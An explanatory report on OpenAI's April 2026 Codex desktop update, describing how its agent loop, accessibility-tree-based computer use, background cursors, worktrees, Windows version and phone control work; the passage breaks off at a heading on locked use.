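# OpenAI's April 2026 Codex update: background computer use, memory and plugins

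## What OpenAI released on April 16, 2026

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, a language model that can use tools to open and edit the files of a software project, run the program, read the error messages and try again. On April 16, 2026, OpenAI released a large update to the Codex desktop app. *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced the update to the more than 3 million developers who, by OpenAI's count, used Codex every week. The update let the agent operate ordinary Mac programs, generate images, keep notes from earlier work, schedule its own tasks and connect to many more outside services. It also added some smaller tools for programmers.

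### The agent loop, threads and projects

Much of what a coding agent does happens in the program around the model. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) calls this program the harness and follows a request through it. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the project. The harness first assembles a prompt containing the request, some standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a note of the folder in which Codex is working. It sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a message to the user, which ends the process, or a tool call, which is a structured request for some action. Here the first tool call might be for the command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats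 until the model returns a message without a tool call, for example a note that it has added the diagram. Bolin calls everything from the request to the final message a "turn", and a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

Codex resends the conversation history with each call to the model, so the prompt grows as the work goes on. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can take in and produce in one call. Once the history passes a certain length, Codex compacts it by replacing it with a shorter version, then continues from there. This makes long tasks possible but loses some detail. OpenAI's *Prompting*, a page of the Codex documentation, describes compaction as summarizing relevant information and discarding less relevant details.

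Most of the April update leaves this loop unchanged. Computer use and plugins let the model make more kinds of tool calls. Codex could already run tasks on a schedule set by the user. With the update, a scheduled turn can also continue an existing conversation with its history intact, and Codex can schedule these turns itself.

A thread is one continuing conversation with Codex, including the user's prompts, the model's output and the tool calls. A user can run several threads at once and return to old ones, though OpenAI advises against letting two threads modify the same files. Local threads run on the user's machine, while cloud threads run in an isolated environment on remote computers, where Codex works on a copy of the code that it fetches from GitHub, the code-hosting service.

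A project is a folder on the user's computer where Codex works, and it can contain threads. OpenAI's *Working with Codex* (2026), a beginner's guide, compares a thread to a ChatGPT chat, except that Codex can act while it talks. A sandbox reduces the risk of unwanted changes outside the project by having the operating system limit the files and network that Codex's commands can reach.

### Codex before April 2026

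OpenAI has used the name Codex for several products that share this loop. The first, in April 2025, was Codex CLI, an open-source tool for the command line, where programmers type instructions to the computer. A cloud agent followed on May 16, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), it was a research preview that ran on the codex-1 model and could work on many tasks in parallel. ChatGPT Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers got it first, and Plus subscribers got it on June 3. By September 2025, OpenAI had also rebuilt the command-line tool and added an extension for code editors (*Introducing upgrades to Codex*).

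OpenAI released the Codex desktop app on February 2, 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models*, Fortune). OpenAI built it because people had begun to run several agents at once, which it thought were hard to supervise from code editors and terminals. *Introducing the Codex app* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an app that shows threads side by side under their projects. Each agent can have its own worktree, a separate working copy of the files, so agents can work on the same code without collisions. The first version already had automations, which are scheduled tasks whose results go into a queue for the user to review. The app ran only on macOS until March 4, when OpenAI released a Windows version.

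In its February announcement, OpenAI described Codex as moving from writing code to using code for other work on the computer. The app could already use skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, for jobs such as making spreadsheets. The April update went much further, because an agent that can click and type can use programs that offer no interface for code.

### The contents of the update

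OpenAI's announcement contains seven main additions:

- Background computer use, with which Codex operates Mac apps by seeing the screen, clicking and typing with its own cursor. Several agents can do this at once while the user works in other apps.
- An in-app browser, in which the user can open a web page and attach comments to it as instructions for the agent.
- Image generation with the model gpt-image-1.5, for mockups, designs and game graphics.
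- More than 90 additional plugins. A plugin is an installable bundle that can combine skills, app integrations and MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to an agent through an open standard, the Model Context Protocol. The new ones included Atlassian Rovo for the project tracker Jira, CircleCI, GitLab Issues and Microsoft Suite.
- Automations that return to an existing thread and keep its context. Codex can also schedule future work for itself and resume a task over days or weeks.
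- Memory, with which Codex carries preferences, corrections and hard-won information from earlier work into later work.
- Suggestions of what to do next, which Codex draws from projects, plugins and memory.

The announcement also lists five other features for software developers: help with GitHub review comments, multiple terminal tabs, connections to remote machines, file previews and a summary pane. OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) includes one more new feature, the ability to start a thread without choosing a project. OpenAI calls these threads chats and recommends them for research, planning and other work that does not begin in a codebase. Codex still gives them their own folder on the user's computer.

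In the announcement, OpenAI labeled only two of these items as early versions. It called memory a "preview" and the remote connections an "alpha", meaning an early test version. In the changelog it also called the in-app browser "early". The unlabeled items were not necessarily equally mature. Computer use worked on one operating system, and the uses OpenAI suggested for it in the changelog were modest: testing native apps, working through simulator flows, changing low-risk settings and reproducing bugs that appear only in a graphical interface. OpenAI advised users in the app's manual, *Codex app features*, to keep computer-use tasks narrow, because the agent's actions can affect apps and system settings outside the project.

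The changelog lists the release under April as version 26.415 but doesn't give the day. *Inside the Codex App Workspace* (Vaughan, 2026), a commentator's walkthrough of the new interface, dates that version to April 16, which agrees with OpenAI's announcement. The number probably stands for April 15, which would make the build a day old at release. Version 26.304 fits the same pattern, since it brought the Windows app that OpenAI announced on March 4.

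Some of the features in the announcement had been released earlier. Version 26.410 had added terminal tabs and sidebar previews for images, PDFs and Markdown files. Version 26.409 had expanded the pull request tools, and version 26.406 had added a list of sources to the side panel. Plugins dated from March, and in February OpenAI had already shown Codex using an image generation skill to make graphics for a racing game. Vaughan counts support for several app windows among the additions of April 16, but OpenAI had listed fixes to multi-window problems before then. The announcement is best read as a summary of several weeks of work, with computer use and memory as the largest additions.

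MacStories, a site that covers Apple software, liked the idea of handing off busywork but questioned how much functionality a single app could support, and whether combining productivity features with developer tools would put off some users.

### The smaller developer features

Support for GitHub reviews is the most developed of the five. Programmers who share a codebase usually propose a change as a pull request, and colleagues comment on particular lines before anyone merges it. The Codex app can now show those comments beside the changed code. The developer asks Codex to address a comment, Codex edits the files, and the app displays the result as a diff, a view of the lines that changed. The developer can then commit the change and push it to GitHub from the same window.

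According to Vaughan, the developer must have installed GitHub's command-line tool and logged in to it, the project must be on the pull request's branch, and Codex needs access to the repository. Without the login, the pane opens but doesn't show the pull request's details. Vaughan argues that the agent gets more exact instructions from a comment on specific lines than from a general request to fix the feedback. That is plausible, though Vaughan offers no measurements. The feature is easy to confuse with a separate service in which Codex writes the review itself. A developer types "@codex review" on a pull request, and Codex posts its findings on GitHub, by default only the more serious ones.

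Each thread has a terminal that opens in the current project. With several terminal tabs, a developer can leave a server running in one and run tests in another. Since March, Codex has been able to read the current thread's terminal, so it can check why a build failed without the user copying the error into the conversation.

The remote connections use SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to another computer over a network. Many programmers work on a "devbox", a remote machine set aside for development, because the code or computing power they need is there. OpenAI calls the remote machine a "connected host" in its glossary. It provides the files, tools and command line while the user directs the work from elsewhere. The alpha label seems accurate, since OpenAI was still fixing problems with remote SSH installation and connection in June.

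The last two features help users check the agent's work. The sidebar can show PDFs, spreadsheets, slides and documents, so users can look at a file and request changes without opening another program. The summary pane, which OpenAI's manual calls the task sidebar, shows the agent's plan, the sources it has used and the files it has produced, so users don't have to scroll through a record of tool calls in a long thread. A preview only makes errors easier to notice, and OpenAI suggests that users also ask Codex how it checked the result.

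### The model at launch

In its announcement, OpenAI named a model for images but not one for the agent itself. According to the changelog, OpenAI had recommended GPT-5.4 for most Codex tasks since March and described it as the first general-purpose model in Codex with native computer-use capabilities. Earlier in April, OpenAI had reduced the models available to people who signed in with ChatGPT to GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2, with a fast model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, for Pro subscribers.

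OpenAI added GPT-5.5 to Codex later in April, between versions 26.417 and 26.423, and made it the recommended model. First impressions of the update are therefore based on GPT-5.4 or an older model, while tests from May may well have used a different model in much the same app.

### Availability

OpenAI released the update to desktop app users who had signed in with a ChatGPT account. Users can also sign in with an API key, which developers use to pay for OpenAI's models by usage, but the April rollout did not include people who signed in that way. OpenAI's *Codex app* lists Plus, Pro, Business, Edu and Enterprise as the ChatGPT plans that include Codex. In February, OpenAI had added the Free and Go plans for a limited time.

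| Feature | At launch in April 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The update in general | Desktop app, with ChatGPT sign-in | In the ChatGPT desktop app from July |
| Computer use | macOS only; not in the European Economic Area (EEA), the UK or Switzerland | Windows in May; Enterprise users outside the excluded regions in June; the EEA, the UK and Switzerland in June, on macOS and Windows |
| Memory | Preview; not for Enterprise, Edu, EU or UK users | The EEA, the UK and Switzerland in June, off by default |
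| Suggestions | Not for Enterprise, Edu, EU or UK users | Not named in the June rollout |

OpenAI's accounts differ on two points. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that computer use would come later to "EU and UK users", and MacRumors repeated this the same day in *OpenAI Codex Update Adds Computer Use, Image Generation, and Memory on Mac* (2026). The changelog gives the wider exclusion shown in the table, which also covers Switzerland and the three EEA countries outside the EU: Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The accounts also differ on Enterprise access. OpenAI announced a delay for Enterprise customers only for memory and suggestions, but in June it listed computer use as a new feature for Enterprise users outside the excluded regions, who had apparently gone without it for about two months.

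The European rollout in June included more than the April features, according to the changelog quoted in *Now in Europe*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. It also had a Chrome extension and Chronicle, an optional research preview that built memories from what was on the user's screen. Chronicle was available only to Pro subscribers on macOS.

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI began merging the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app, as it announced in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). Codex is available there alongside Chat and Work on every plan, including Free. Existing Codex app users received the new app as an ordinary update.

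## How Codex sees and operates a Mac app

Computer use lets the model read a window's contents or click one of its buttons the same way it runs a command. OpenAI ships the feature as a plugin that users install from the Codex settings. The newer ChatGPT desktop app offers a plugin of the same name. OpenAI has published only a general account of how the plugin works, so some of the detail here comes from outsiders who tested it or looked through its files.

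### One step, from request to check

A task begins when the user names an app. *Computer Use*, OpenAI's manual page for the feature, lists three ways to start one: type @ and the app's name, type @Computer, or ask for computer use in ordinary words. It advises users to describe the exact app, window or sequence of screens. In *Computer use in Codex*, a video OpenAI released in May 2026, Ari Weinstein, whose team built the feature, asks for a new Mac virtual machine in the app UTM. When he types @, a list of the apps on his computer appears. Codex then opens UTM and starts clicking through the setup with its cursor.

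The video doesn't show what passes between the model and the app at each click. The best source for that is *Codex App の Computer Use は何をしているのか* ("What is Computer Use in the Codex app doing?"), a 2026 post on Qiita, a Japanese site for programmers. According to the post, the plugin contains a skill and an MCP server with nine tools. One tool lists the Mac's apps, and another, `get_app_state`, returns the current contents of an app's window. The other seven act on the window by clicking, performing a secondary action, setting a value, scrolling, dragging, pressing a key or typing text.

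The author tried them on Apple's Stocks app. The first reading returned the welcome screen that Stocks shows at first launch, with a Continue button. After a click on Continue, the next reading contained a watchlist and news, including the Nikkei 225 index at 62,713.65. From the author's observations, one step goes roughly like this:

1. Codex calls `get_app_state`. The plugin returns a text description of the window, in which interface elements have numbers, together with a picture of it.
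2. The model chooses an action and returns it as a tool call, for example a click on element 12 in Stocks.
3. The plugin carries out the click.
4. The plugin returns a fresh description and picture with the result of the click.
5. The model looks for the change it wanted, then either acts again or ends the turn with a message.

The last two items matter because a click can fail without any error. The button may be disabled, or the app may need another second to respond. In *Tactile*, Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) describe similar tools that they built for agents on the Mac, with checking as a separate stage. After each action, their agent looks for a changed value, a closed dialog or a new item in a list. If it finds only weak evidence, it records that instead of assuming success. Some apps give no reliable sign either way, so the agent can't know whether the action worked. Codex's plugin supplies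 evidence for this kind of check, but OpenAI hasn't said how strictly the model uses it to check each step.

### The accessibility tree

The text description appears to come from the accessibility tree, the structured account of a window that macOS provides for screen readers. A blind user can't see that a gray rectangle is a button, so the app identifies it as one in a form that other software can read. Here is an invented extract for a window in a note-taking app called Fieldnotes:

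```
1  AXWindow "Welcome to Fieldnotes"
   2  AXStaticText "What is your email address?"
   3  AXTextField "Email address", value "ana@example.com"
   4  AXButton "Continue", disabled, action AXPress
```

Each line describes one element. The word beginning with AX is its role, and the text in quotation marks is its name. The line then gives its value (if any), its state and the actions it supports. The indentation shows that the window contains the other three elements. The numbers let the model refer to an element in a tool call. A real tree also records each element's position and size, and is usually far longer.

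From these four lines, the model can determine that the window has one text field, which already contains an address, and that the Continue button is disabled. To change the address, it can set the value of element 3. Once the button is enabled, it can click element 4 without locating it on the screen. The Qiita author suspects that this is why computer use in Codex feels faster than expected.

Software that reads the tree can also act without simulating a mouse. If a button supports AXPress, a program can have macOS press it directly, wherever it is on the screen. Liu and colleagues use this method when they can. OpenAI's plugin may do the same, but its main programs are compiled, so outsiders can't read the code to check.

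In OpenAI's *Computer use in Codex*, Weinstein gives three advantages of the accessibility text. The model can read parts of a window that the user would have to scroll to see. It can better identify each element's role. And because Codex doesn't necessarily need images, it can use faster, text-only models such as Codex-Spark. In his demonstration, Spark sends a message in Apple's Messages app in about a second.

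### Screenshots and coordinates

The older method uses only pictures, and OpenAI still offers it to developers who build their own agents. OpenAI's guide *Computer use* describes a loop in which the model receives a screenshot and returns actions such as clicks, drags and key presses. The developer's program performs them and sends back a new screenshot. The model specifies a click as a point in the picture, so accuracy depends partly on the image, and OpenAI recommends sending it at full resolution, up to 10.24 million pixels. A developer who shrinks the picture to save tokens (the small chunks of text or image a model processes) has to convert the model's coordinates back to the original scale, or the click will land in the wrong place.

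A screenshot shows what a sighted user would see, including colors, charts, photographs and text that doesn't fit its box. It also works with any program that draws on the screen. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents on desktop, mobile and web software, uses only screenshots in its main tests to avoid assuming that every app provides clean accessibility data.

But a screenshot can leave out information the model needs. As Liu and colleagues point out, it can show the word "Send" without revealing whether the word belongs to a button, or whether the button is enabled. When a click fails, it is hard to tell whether the model chose the wrong control or chose the right one and missed it by a few pixels.

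The accessibility tree avoids that guesswork only if the app's developer has filled it in properly. *Screen2AX* (Muryn, Sumyk and colleagues, 2025) found that only 33% of macOS applications offered full accessibility support. Names are often missing. A toolbar with three icons might appear in the tree as three buttons that the model can press, with no names to show which one deletes the file. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) found that in a collection of app screens used to train agents, about 43% of the elements counted as needing a description had none. For input controls, the share was 73%. The study's terminology suggests that the screens came from Android apps, so the shares may be different on the Mac. The count also includes some decorative images that don't need a description.

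Some controls are missing from the tree. *ScaleCUA* (2025), which collected training data for computer-use agents, found this in several of Apple's own utilities, most notably System Settings, and had to recover the missing controls by running image recognition on screenshots. Apps may also expose a video timeline, game or drawing canvas as a single element, or not at all.

A tree can also be out of date. In *Inside macOS window internals*, Bonacci (2026) describes building an open-source imitation of OpenAI's feature in the week after its release. He found that apps made with Electron, a framework that runs web technology inside a desktop app, stop updating their trees when another window covers them. Slack, Notion and the code editor VS Code are all Electron apps. An agent that relied on such a tree could look for a dialog that had already closed. Bonacci got around this with an undocumented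 macOS function, but his workaround doesn't show how OpenAI handles the problem.

Even a complete and current tree can be awkward to use. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*, a review from the day after the release, warns that a useful control can sit 20 levels deep. Developers put elements inside containers to arrange them on the screen, and those containers can appear in the tree too. The tree can also be large. When Liu and colleagues logged an agent scheduling a Zoom meeting, their software kept 52 elements from the first window, but later readings contained hundreds, with 468 when the date picker was open.

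All that text goes into the prompt. *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of why computer-use agents are slow, found that the tree can add thousands of tokens at every step. In its small sample of tasks, one per application, the agent needed more steps with the tree than with screenshots alone in VS Code and Chrome. Filtering out decorative and off-screen elements before the model reads the tree can shorten the prompt, but it can also remove a button that the task needs. How OpenAI filters or formats the tree is unknown.

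### When Codex falls back on other methods

According to MacStories, Codex relies mainly on the accessibility tree. It can also take screenshots, simulate clicks at particular coordinates and run AppleScript, but the reviewer calls these fallback measures. AppleScript is Apple's language for controlling apps through commands their developers provide. OpenAI has published no rule for when the model should switch between methods.

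Screenshots are probably more than a fallback. The Qiita author received one along with the text even after clicking an ordinary button with a clear label. So the model seems to get both routinely, at least when it can process images, and can use the picture when the text isn't enough. Bonacci's own program also provides both by default. The tree shows what the agent can click, and the picture helps when two buttons have the same label or none. Clicking at coordinates is a fallback in his program too, for canvases and other areas that the tree doesn't describe.

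AppleScript seems to work differently, since none of the nine tools that the Qiita author found runs it. Codex presumably runs AppleScript with a command, as it would any other script. This method is fast, but it works only when an app provides the right AppleScript command. MacStories asked both Codex and Personal Computer, a rival agent from the AI company Perplexity, to play an album in Apple's Music app. Personal Computer couldn't start playback through AppleScript, while Codex opened the album with its cursor and pressed Play. That was only one trial, but it shows that clicking can work when AppleScript doesn't.

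Experimental evidence also supports using the tree first and pictures second. When Liu and colleagues gave Codex their own tools, which follow that order, its success rate on Mac tasks rose by 10 percentage points in apps with good accessibility data and by about 5.6 points in apps with poor data. They seem to have tested the command-line version of Codex, so the figures support the approach rather than OpenAI's plugin in particular.

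OpenAI has confirmed only part of this. Its April announcement mentioned only "seeing, clicking, and typing". The OpenAI manual page lists screenshots, windows, menus, keyboard input and the clipboard among the things Codex can view or interact with, but doesn't mention the accessibility tree. Weinstein's explanation in the video is therefore the main confirmation that Codex reads accessibility text. The order of preference comes from MacStories, which based it on months of testing an earlier product and on references to the tree in the model's reasoning. The details of the nine tools and their output come from direct observation of one version of the plugin from May. The Qiita article also sketches how the plugin's programs communicate, but labels that part as inference.

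### From Sky to Codex

The earlier product was Sky, a Mac app by Software Applications Incorporated, where Weinstein was co-founder and chief executive. Cassinelli's *Shortcuts Lead Ari Weinstein, Now at OpenAI, Talking Computer Use for Codex* traces Weinstein's work back to Workflow, an automation app that he co-founded and later turned into Shortcuts at Apple. Shortcuts lets people chain together actions from different apps. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Acquires AI Startup Founded by Former Apple Employees* (2025) reports that former Apple employees founded the company behind Sky in 2023, and that some of them had helped create the technology behind Shortcuts.

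Sky floated over the desktop, took requests in ordinary language, and could interpret what was on the screen and act in the user's apps. On October 23, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it had acquired Sky's developer and that the whole team, roughly a dozen people according to Bloomberg, would join OpenAI. It didn't disclose the price but said that an investment fund associated with its chief executive, Sam Altman, had held a passive stake in the company. Two other executives led the deal, and independent committees of OpenAI's board approved it.

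OpenAI said at the time that it would bring Sky's Mac integration into ChatGPT. Codex got it first, about six months later. The MacStories reviewer, who had tested Sky in 2025, recognized the screens that guide users through granting permissions. In the Codex configuration file, he found the path to a program called SkyComputerUseClient inside the computer-use plugin. The later version described in the Qiita article includes the same program and a second one called SkyComputerUseService. Codex starts SkyComputerUseClient as the MCP server that provides the nine tools. SkyComputerUseService seems to handle the screen, keyboard and mouse.

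There is little reason to doubt that these programs are linked to the Sky app, although the Qiita author was careful not to assume so from the name, having found no statement from OpenAI that linked them. In OpenAI's video, the interviewer credits Weinstein with bringing his knowledge of Sky into Codex. Introducing an interview with the Codex project lead in *Inside OpenAI’s Codex with Andrew Ambrosino*, Voorhees (2026) also writes that computer use came with the acquisition.

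Codex differs from Sky, which ran on Anthropic's Claude models and which MacStories found considerably slower. Weinstein says in the video that OpenAI used to train dedicated models for computer use, for earlier products such as Operator and ChatGPT agent. The research team has since built those abilities into the main GPT models, so the model that clicks through an app can also edit the app's source code.

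### Reproducing and fixing an onboarding bug

One sample prompt on the OpenAI manual page depends on this combination. Codex has to open an app, reproduce a bug in the app's onboarding (the screens shown to new users), fix the smallest piece of code that causes it, and go through the same screens again after each change.

Suppose the app is Fieldnotes, the invented one from earlier. A user has reported that if you enter your email address, continue to the second screen and then go back, the Continue button stays gray and you can't proceed.

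Codex first builds and starts the app with ordinary commands. If the onboarding appears only at first launch, Codex also has to clear the app's saved settings. It then reads the window, types an address into the text field and clicks Continue. On the second screen it clicks Back and reads the window again. This gives the extract shown earlier, in which the field contains a valid address but the button is disabled. Codex has now reproduced the bug and identified the exact actions that lead to it.

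Next it searches the source code for whatever enables the button. It might find that the app checks the address only when the text changes. When the user comes back to the first screen, the app restores the old text without the user typing anything, so the check never runs. Codex adds a line that runs the check whenever the screen appears. These steps are normal coding work and don't require Codex to click anything.

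Codex then rebuilds the app, clears the settings again and repeats the same steps, typing the address, clicking Continue and clicking Back. The element numbers may have changed in the new build, so it has to find each control again by its role and name. This time the tree lists Continue as enabled. Codex should still click it, because an enabled button can fail to open the next screen. If the second screen appears, the fix has worked for this sequence of actions. The fix could still have broken a different sequence, which the project's automated tests might catch.

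The tree was enough here because the fault was in the button's state. If the button had been hidden below the edge of the window, the tree might have looked normal, and Codex would have needed the picture to notice the problem.

MacStories tested Codex on a real task with the same structure. Its reviewer was developing a skill that teaches coding agents to create shortcuts for Apple's Shortcuts app. Codex used the skill to create dozens of shortcuts, installed them by clicking, opened each one to check its output, and began using the errors to improve the skill's instructions. The task was still running after six hours.

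Developers can also let Codex explore an app when they have no known bug to investigate. A commenter quoted in Michael Tsai's roundup *Codex for Almost Everything* recommends asking it to work out how to do something in your app without hints, as in a test with a new user. The commenter found that this quickly exposed unclear messages. The test takes little effort and is probably useful, but it can miss problems because an agent that reads the tree may find a button that a person would never have scrolled down to.

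### When another tool is better

OpenAI recommends computer use for tasks that depend on a graphical interface and are hard to check through files or command output alone. For much other work, it prefers more direct methods. The table combines information from the manual page and OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, a later guide for the ChatGPT desktop app.

| Task | Suggested tool |
|---|---|
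| Editing project files or running tests | File edits and commands |
| Getting data from a service that has a plugin or MCP server | That plugin or server |
| Checking a web app under development | The in-app browser |
| Working on a website where the user is signed in | The Chrome plugin |
| Testing a desktop app or an iPhone simulator | Computer use |
| Changing a setting that has no command | Computer use |
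| Moving through several desktop apps | Computer use |

The main reason to use a plugin instead of computer use is reliability. A plugin can return a list of tickets as data, and the same request works the same way tomorrow. With computer use, Codex has to find the list on the screen, scroll through it and cope with any redesign. jxnl.co's *Three Ways Codex Can Use a Computer* (2026), by a frequent user, calls computer use the most powerful option but usually the slowest, because the agent has to look, click, wait and look again. It recommends choosing the narrowest tool that can finish the job.

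Direct file edits are also easier to review. OpenAI warns that changes made through a desktop app may not appear in the Codex review pane until the app has saved them to disk and the project tracks the file, so a developer who checks only the pane could miss them. To show Codex something without having it operate the app, the user can take an Appshot, a feature covered in the later OpenAI guide. It attaches a screenshot of the frontmost Mac window to a conversation, along with any text the app makes available.

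Codex sometimes chooses between computer use and a dedicated plugin or skill itself. According to the Qiita post, the computer use plugin's skill contains instructions to prefer a dedicated plugin or skill when one can complete the task. The model's decision can still be hard to predict. During a live OpenAI demonstration in May 2026, a presenter asked Codex to create a ticket in Linear, a project tracker. Codex checked its connectors, then created the ticket by clicking through Linear's interface, although the presenter had planned to save computer use for the next demo.

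Users can name their preferred tool in the prompt. The jxnl.co post describes keeping rules for choosing tools in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that Codex reads. It also describes a job that needed several tools. Codex read feedback in Slack, changed a video accordingly and rendered a new version. The Slack integration couldn't upload files, so Codex switched to computer use to click "Add file" and post the video.

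## How several agents work in the background

On the Mac, Codex can click through one app in the background while the user writes an email in another, and several agents can work in different apps at once. A Mac has one pointer and sends typing to one window at a time, so an agent that uses the pointer and keyboard as a person does makes the user wait. In OpenAI's *Computer use in Codex*, Weinstein says that every earlier implementation he had seen took over the whole computer in this way.

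### What "background" means

Cua, the project behind Bonacci's open-source imitation of the feature, defines background operation as acting in an app without raising its window, moving the real pointer or changing which app is in front. Codex appears to meet this definition. MacStories found that its cursors didn't bring apps forward, and Weinstein shows in the video that Codex's cursor is separate from his.

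The extra cursor may be mostly for the user's benefit. If Codex presses a button through the accessibility tree, it doesn't need a pointer. Weinstein says OpenAI animates one anyway because people want to understand what the agent is doing. According to MacStories, the cursor wiggles while the model is thinking and takes its color from the wallpaper.

OpenAI hasn't explained how its agents can click in a window that isn't at the front. Its announcement says agents can work on a Mac "without interfering with your own work in other apps". In VentureBeat's *OpenAI drastically updates Codex desktop app to use all other apps*, OpenAI's Caffrey Lynch contrasts this with "taking over your entire computer". The best public guide is Bonacci's account of building his own version, which shows what macOS allows, though OpenAI may use a different method.

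Bonacci first used the standard function for creating a mouse click at a point on the screen. The pointer jumped to that point, because macOS puts these clicks in the same stream as clicks from the physical mouse. He then sent the click to a single app's process. The pointer stayed still, but Chrome silently discarded the clicks because they lacked data that real clicks include. Bringing Chrome to the front, clicking and switching back would have worked, and he writes that other tools do this. But it interrupts the user and can switch them to a different desktop if the window is there.

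Bonacci solved the problem with SkyLight, an undocumented Apple framework that controls windows. When an app becomes active, macOS tells it to expect input and separately brings its window forward. He copied a technique from yabai, a window manager, that tells the app to expect input without bringing its window forward. He then sent clicks through a SkyLight function so that Chrome would accept them. Some controls on web pages, such as a video's play button, also needed a decoy click outside every window just before the real one. Keystrokes were easier, since macOS can deliver them to one app without SkyLight.

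This method still has gaps. Right-clicks on web content arrive as left-clicks. The 3D program Blender and many games ignore clicks sent this way, so Bonacci's program has to bring them to the front. Codex may have the same gaps, or OpenAI may have found another way. Bonacci suspects the Sky team's background at Apple helped.

### Dividing the work among threads

The simplest way to divide work is to give each thread a separate task. In the video, while Codex is still setting up the virtual machine in UTM, Weinstein has it play music in Spotify and add a reminder in Apple's Reminders app, with a separate cursor in each app. A single request can also cover several apps. The MacStories reviewer asked for a summary of some Slack channels, his timeline in the social media app Ivory and his feeds in the news reader Unread. Codex scrolled through all three with parallel cursors while he answered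 email, then combined the results into one report. These were easy cases, because no two agents needed the same app and the reviewer's task involved only reading.

When starting a thread, the user chooses whether it runs in Local, Worktree or Cloud mode. In Local mode, Codex edits the project folder directly. If two Local threads change code in the same project at once, one can overwrite a file that the other has just read and is about to change.

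Worktree mode prevents this by giving each thread its own worktree, a separate copy of the project's files. Worktrees are a feature of Git, the system most programmers use to record their code's history, and all of a project's worktrees share one history. Suppose one thread is fixing the onboarding in Fieldnotes, the invented app from earlier, while another redesigns its settings screen. Each edits and tests its own copy, so neither is affected by the other's unfinished changes. When both are done, the developer merges the results. If both threads changed the same lines, Git stops the merge and shows the two versions, and someone has to choose between them.

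Git lets a branch, which is a named line of changes, be open in only one worktree at a time, so a developer can't have the branch that Codex is using open in the terminal as well. The app's Handoff function moves work between the two. *Codex CLI Desktop Integration Patterns* (Vaughan, 2026) advises treating it as a transfer, not as a way to make a second copy.

Worktrees separate only files. Two copies of Fieldnotes might still use the same test database, or two development servers might try to use the same network port. A folder that isn't under Git can't have worktrees.

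### Sharing an app, an account or a clipboard

Two agents in the same app have no equivalent of a worktree to separate their work, and neither do an agent and its user. A window has one selected tab, one scroll position and one set of open dialogs, and anyone who changes them changes them for everyone using the window. An online account has one set of data on a server, however many browsers are signed in to it. The clipboard is shared too, so if Codex copies something between the user's copy and paste, the user pastes what Codex copied. A second cursor doesn't give the agent its own version of any of these, and OpenAI's promise of no interference covers only the user's work in *other* apps.

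In an invented example of a collision, the developer of Fieldnotes asks Codex to delete some test accounts on an administration page in Chrome.

1. Codex reads the page. The fourth row is a test account and the fifth is a paying customer. Each row has a Delete button.
2. While the model is choosing its next action, the developer opens the same Chrome window and sorts the list by date. The paying customer moves to the fourth row.
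3. Codex clicks Delete in the fourth row.
4. Codex reads the page again. The test account is still there, but the customer is gone.

Codex can detect the mistake in the last reading, but by then it has deleted the account. Git would have kept both versions. Software can lower the risk by checking the target again just before it acts. Cua's program, for example, rejects an ambiguous target before it sends a click. OpenAI hasn't said whether its plugin has a similar check.

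Two agents can interfere with each other if they work in the same app. Vaughan's article on the April release repeats OpenAI's instruction not to run two computer-use tasks in one app at once, because each agent may act on a window that the other has already changed. A later article, *Codex Computer Use and Locked Mac Remote Desktop* (Vaughan, 2026), lists running two tasks in the same app as something Codex can't do. It's unclear whether Codex would refuse the second task or just do it badly.

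OpenAI advises users to give Codex one app or sequence of screens at a time and to cancel the task if it starts using the wrong window. Users who want to keep browsing should ask Codex to use a different browser. This would have helped in the example, since sorting the list in one browser doesn't rearrange it in another. But if the developer had been editing the same accounts as Codex, both browsers would have been changing the same data, and the only safe arrangement would have been for either the developer or Codex to leave those accounts alone until the other had finished.

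### The Windows version

OpenAI released computer use for Windows on May 29, 2026, in version 26.527 of the app. According to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use*, the feature runs on the active desktop and can't work in the background while the user stays in the same Windows session. Codex moves the real pointer, so the user has to stop using the computer while it works, and two agents can't sensibly work on the same desktop at once.

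Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Computer Use on Windows*, suggests running Codex in a virtual machine, which has its own desktop, or following the task from a phone. OpenAI made the phone option possible the same day by letting the ChatGPT mobile app connect to Codex on Windows 11 as well as on the Mac, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App on Windows*.

In another article on the Windows release, Vaughan says the agent must work in the foreground because it needs to capture what is visible on the screen. That may be true of OpenAI's version, but Cua's program can press buttons in the background on Windows through UI Automation, the counterpart to the Mac's accessibility interface.

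The limit was still in place in June, when jxnl.co described Codex as taking over the active desktop on Windows. OpenAI's guide to the newer ChatGPT desktop app neither repeats the limit nor mentions a background mode for Windows. Windows users should probably still expect Codex to take over the desktop during a task.

### Starting tasks from a phone

Users have been able to direct Codex from a phone since May 14, 2026, when OpenAI added it to the ChatGPT mobile app (Axios, *OpenAI brings Codex to your phone*, 2026). To connect the phone to a computer, the user selects "Set up Codex mobile" in the desktop app and scans a QR code with the phone. According to OpenAI's *Remote connections*, the phone sends instructions and approvals to the computer (the host), which works with its own files, plugins and signed-in websites. The user can view code changes, test results and screenshots on the phone.

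According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, users can reach supported Codex conversations from the desktop app through the Remote tab in the ChatGPT mobile app. The host computer has to stay awake and online. A Mac laptop needs to be plugged in, and it also needs an external display if its lid is closed. A cloud thread can continue while the user's own machine is asleep.

At first, Codex also couldn't use apps while the Mac was locked. Vaughan warned in his article on the April release that if the Mac locked during a scheduled task, computer use would fail silently. People who wanted Codex to use apps while they were out had to leave their Macs unlocked, so anyone nearby could use them too.

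### Locked use

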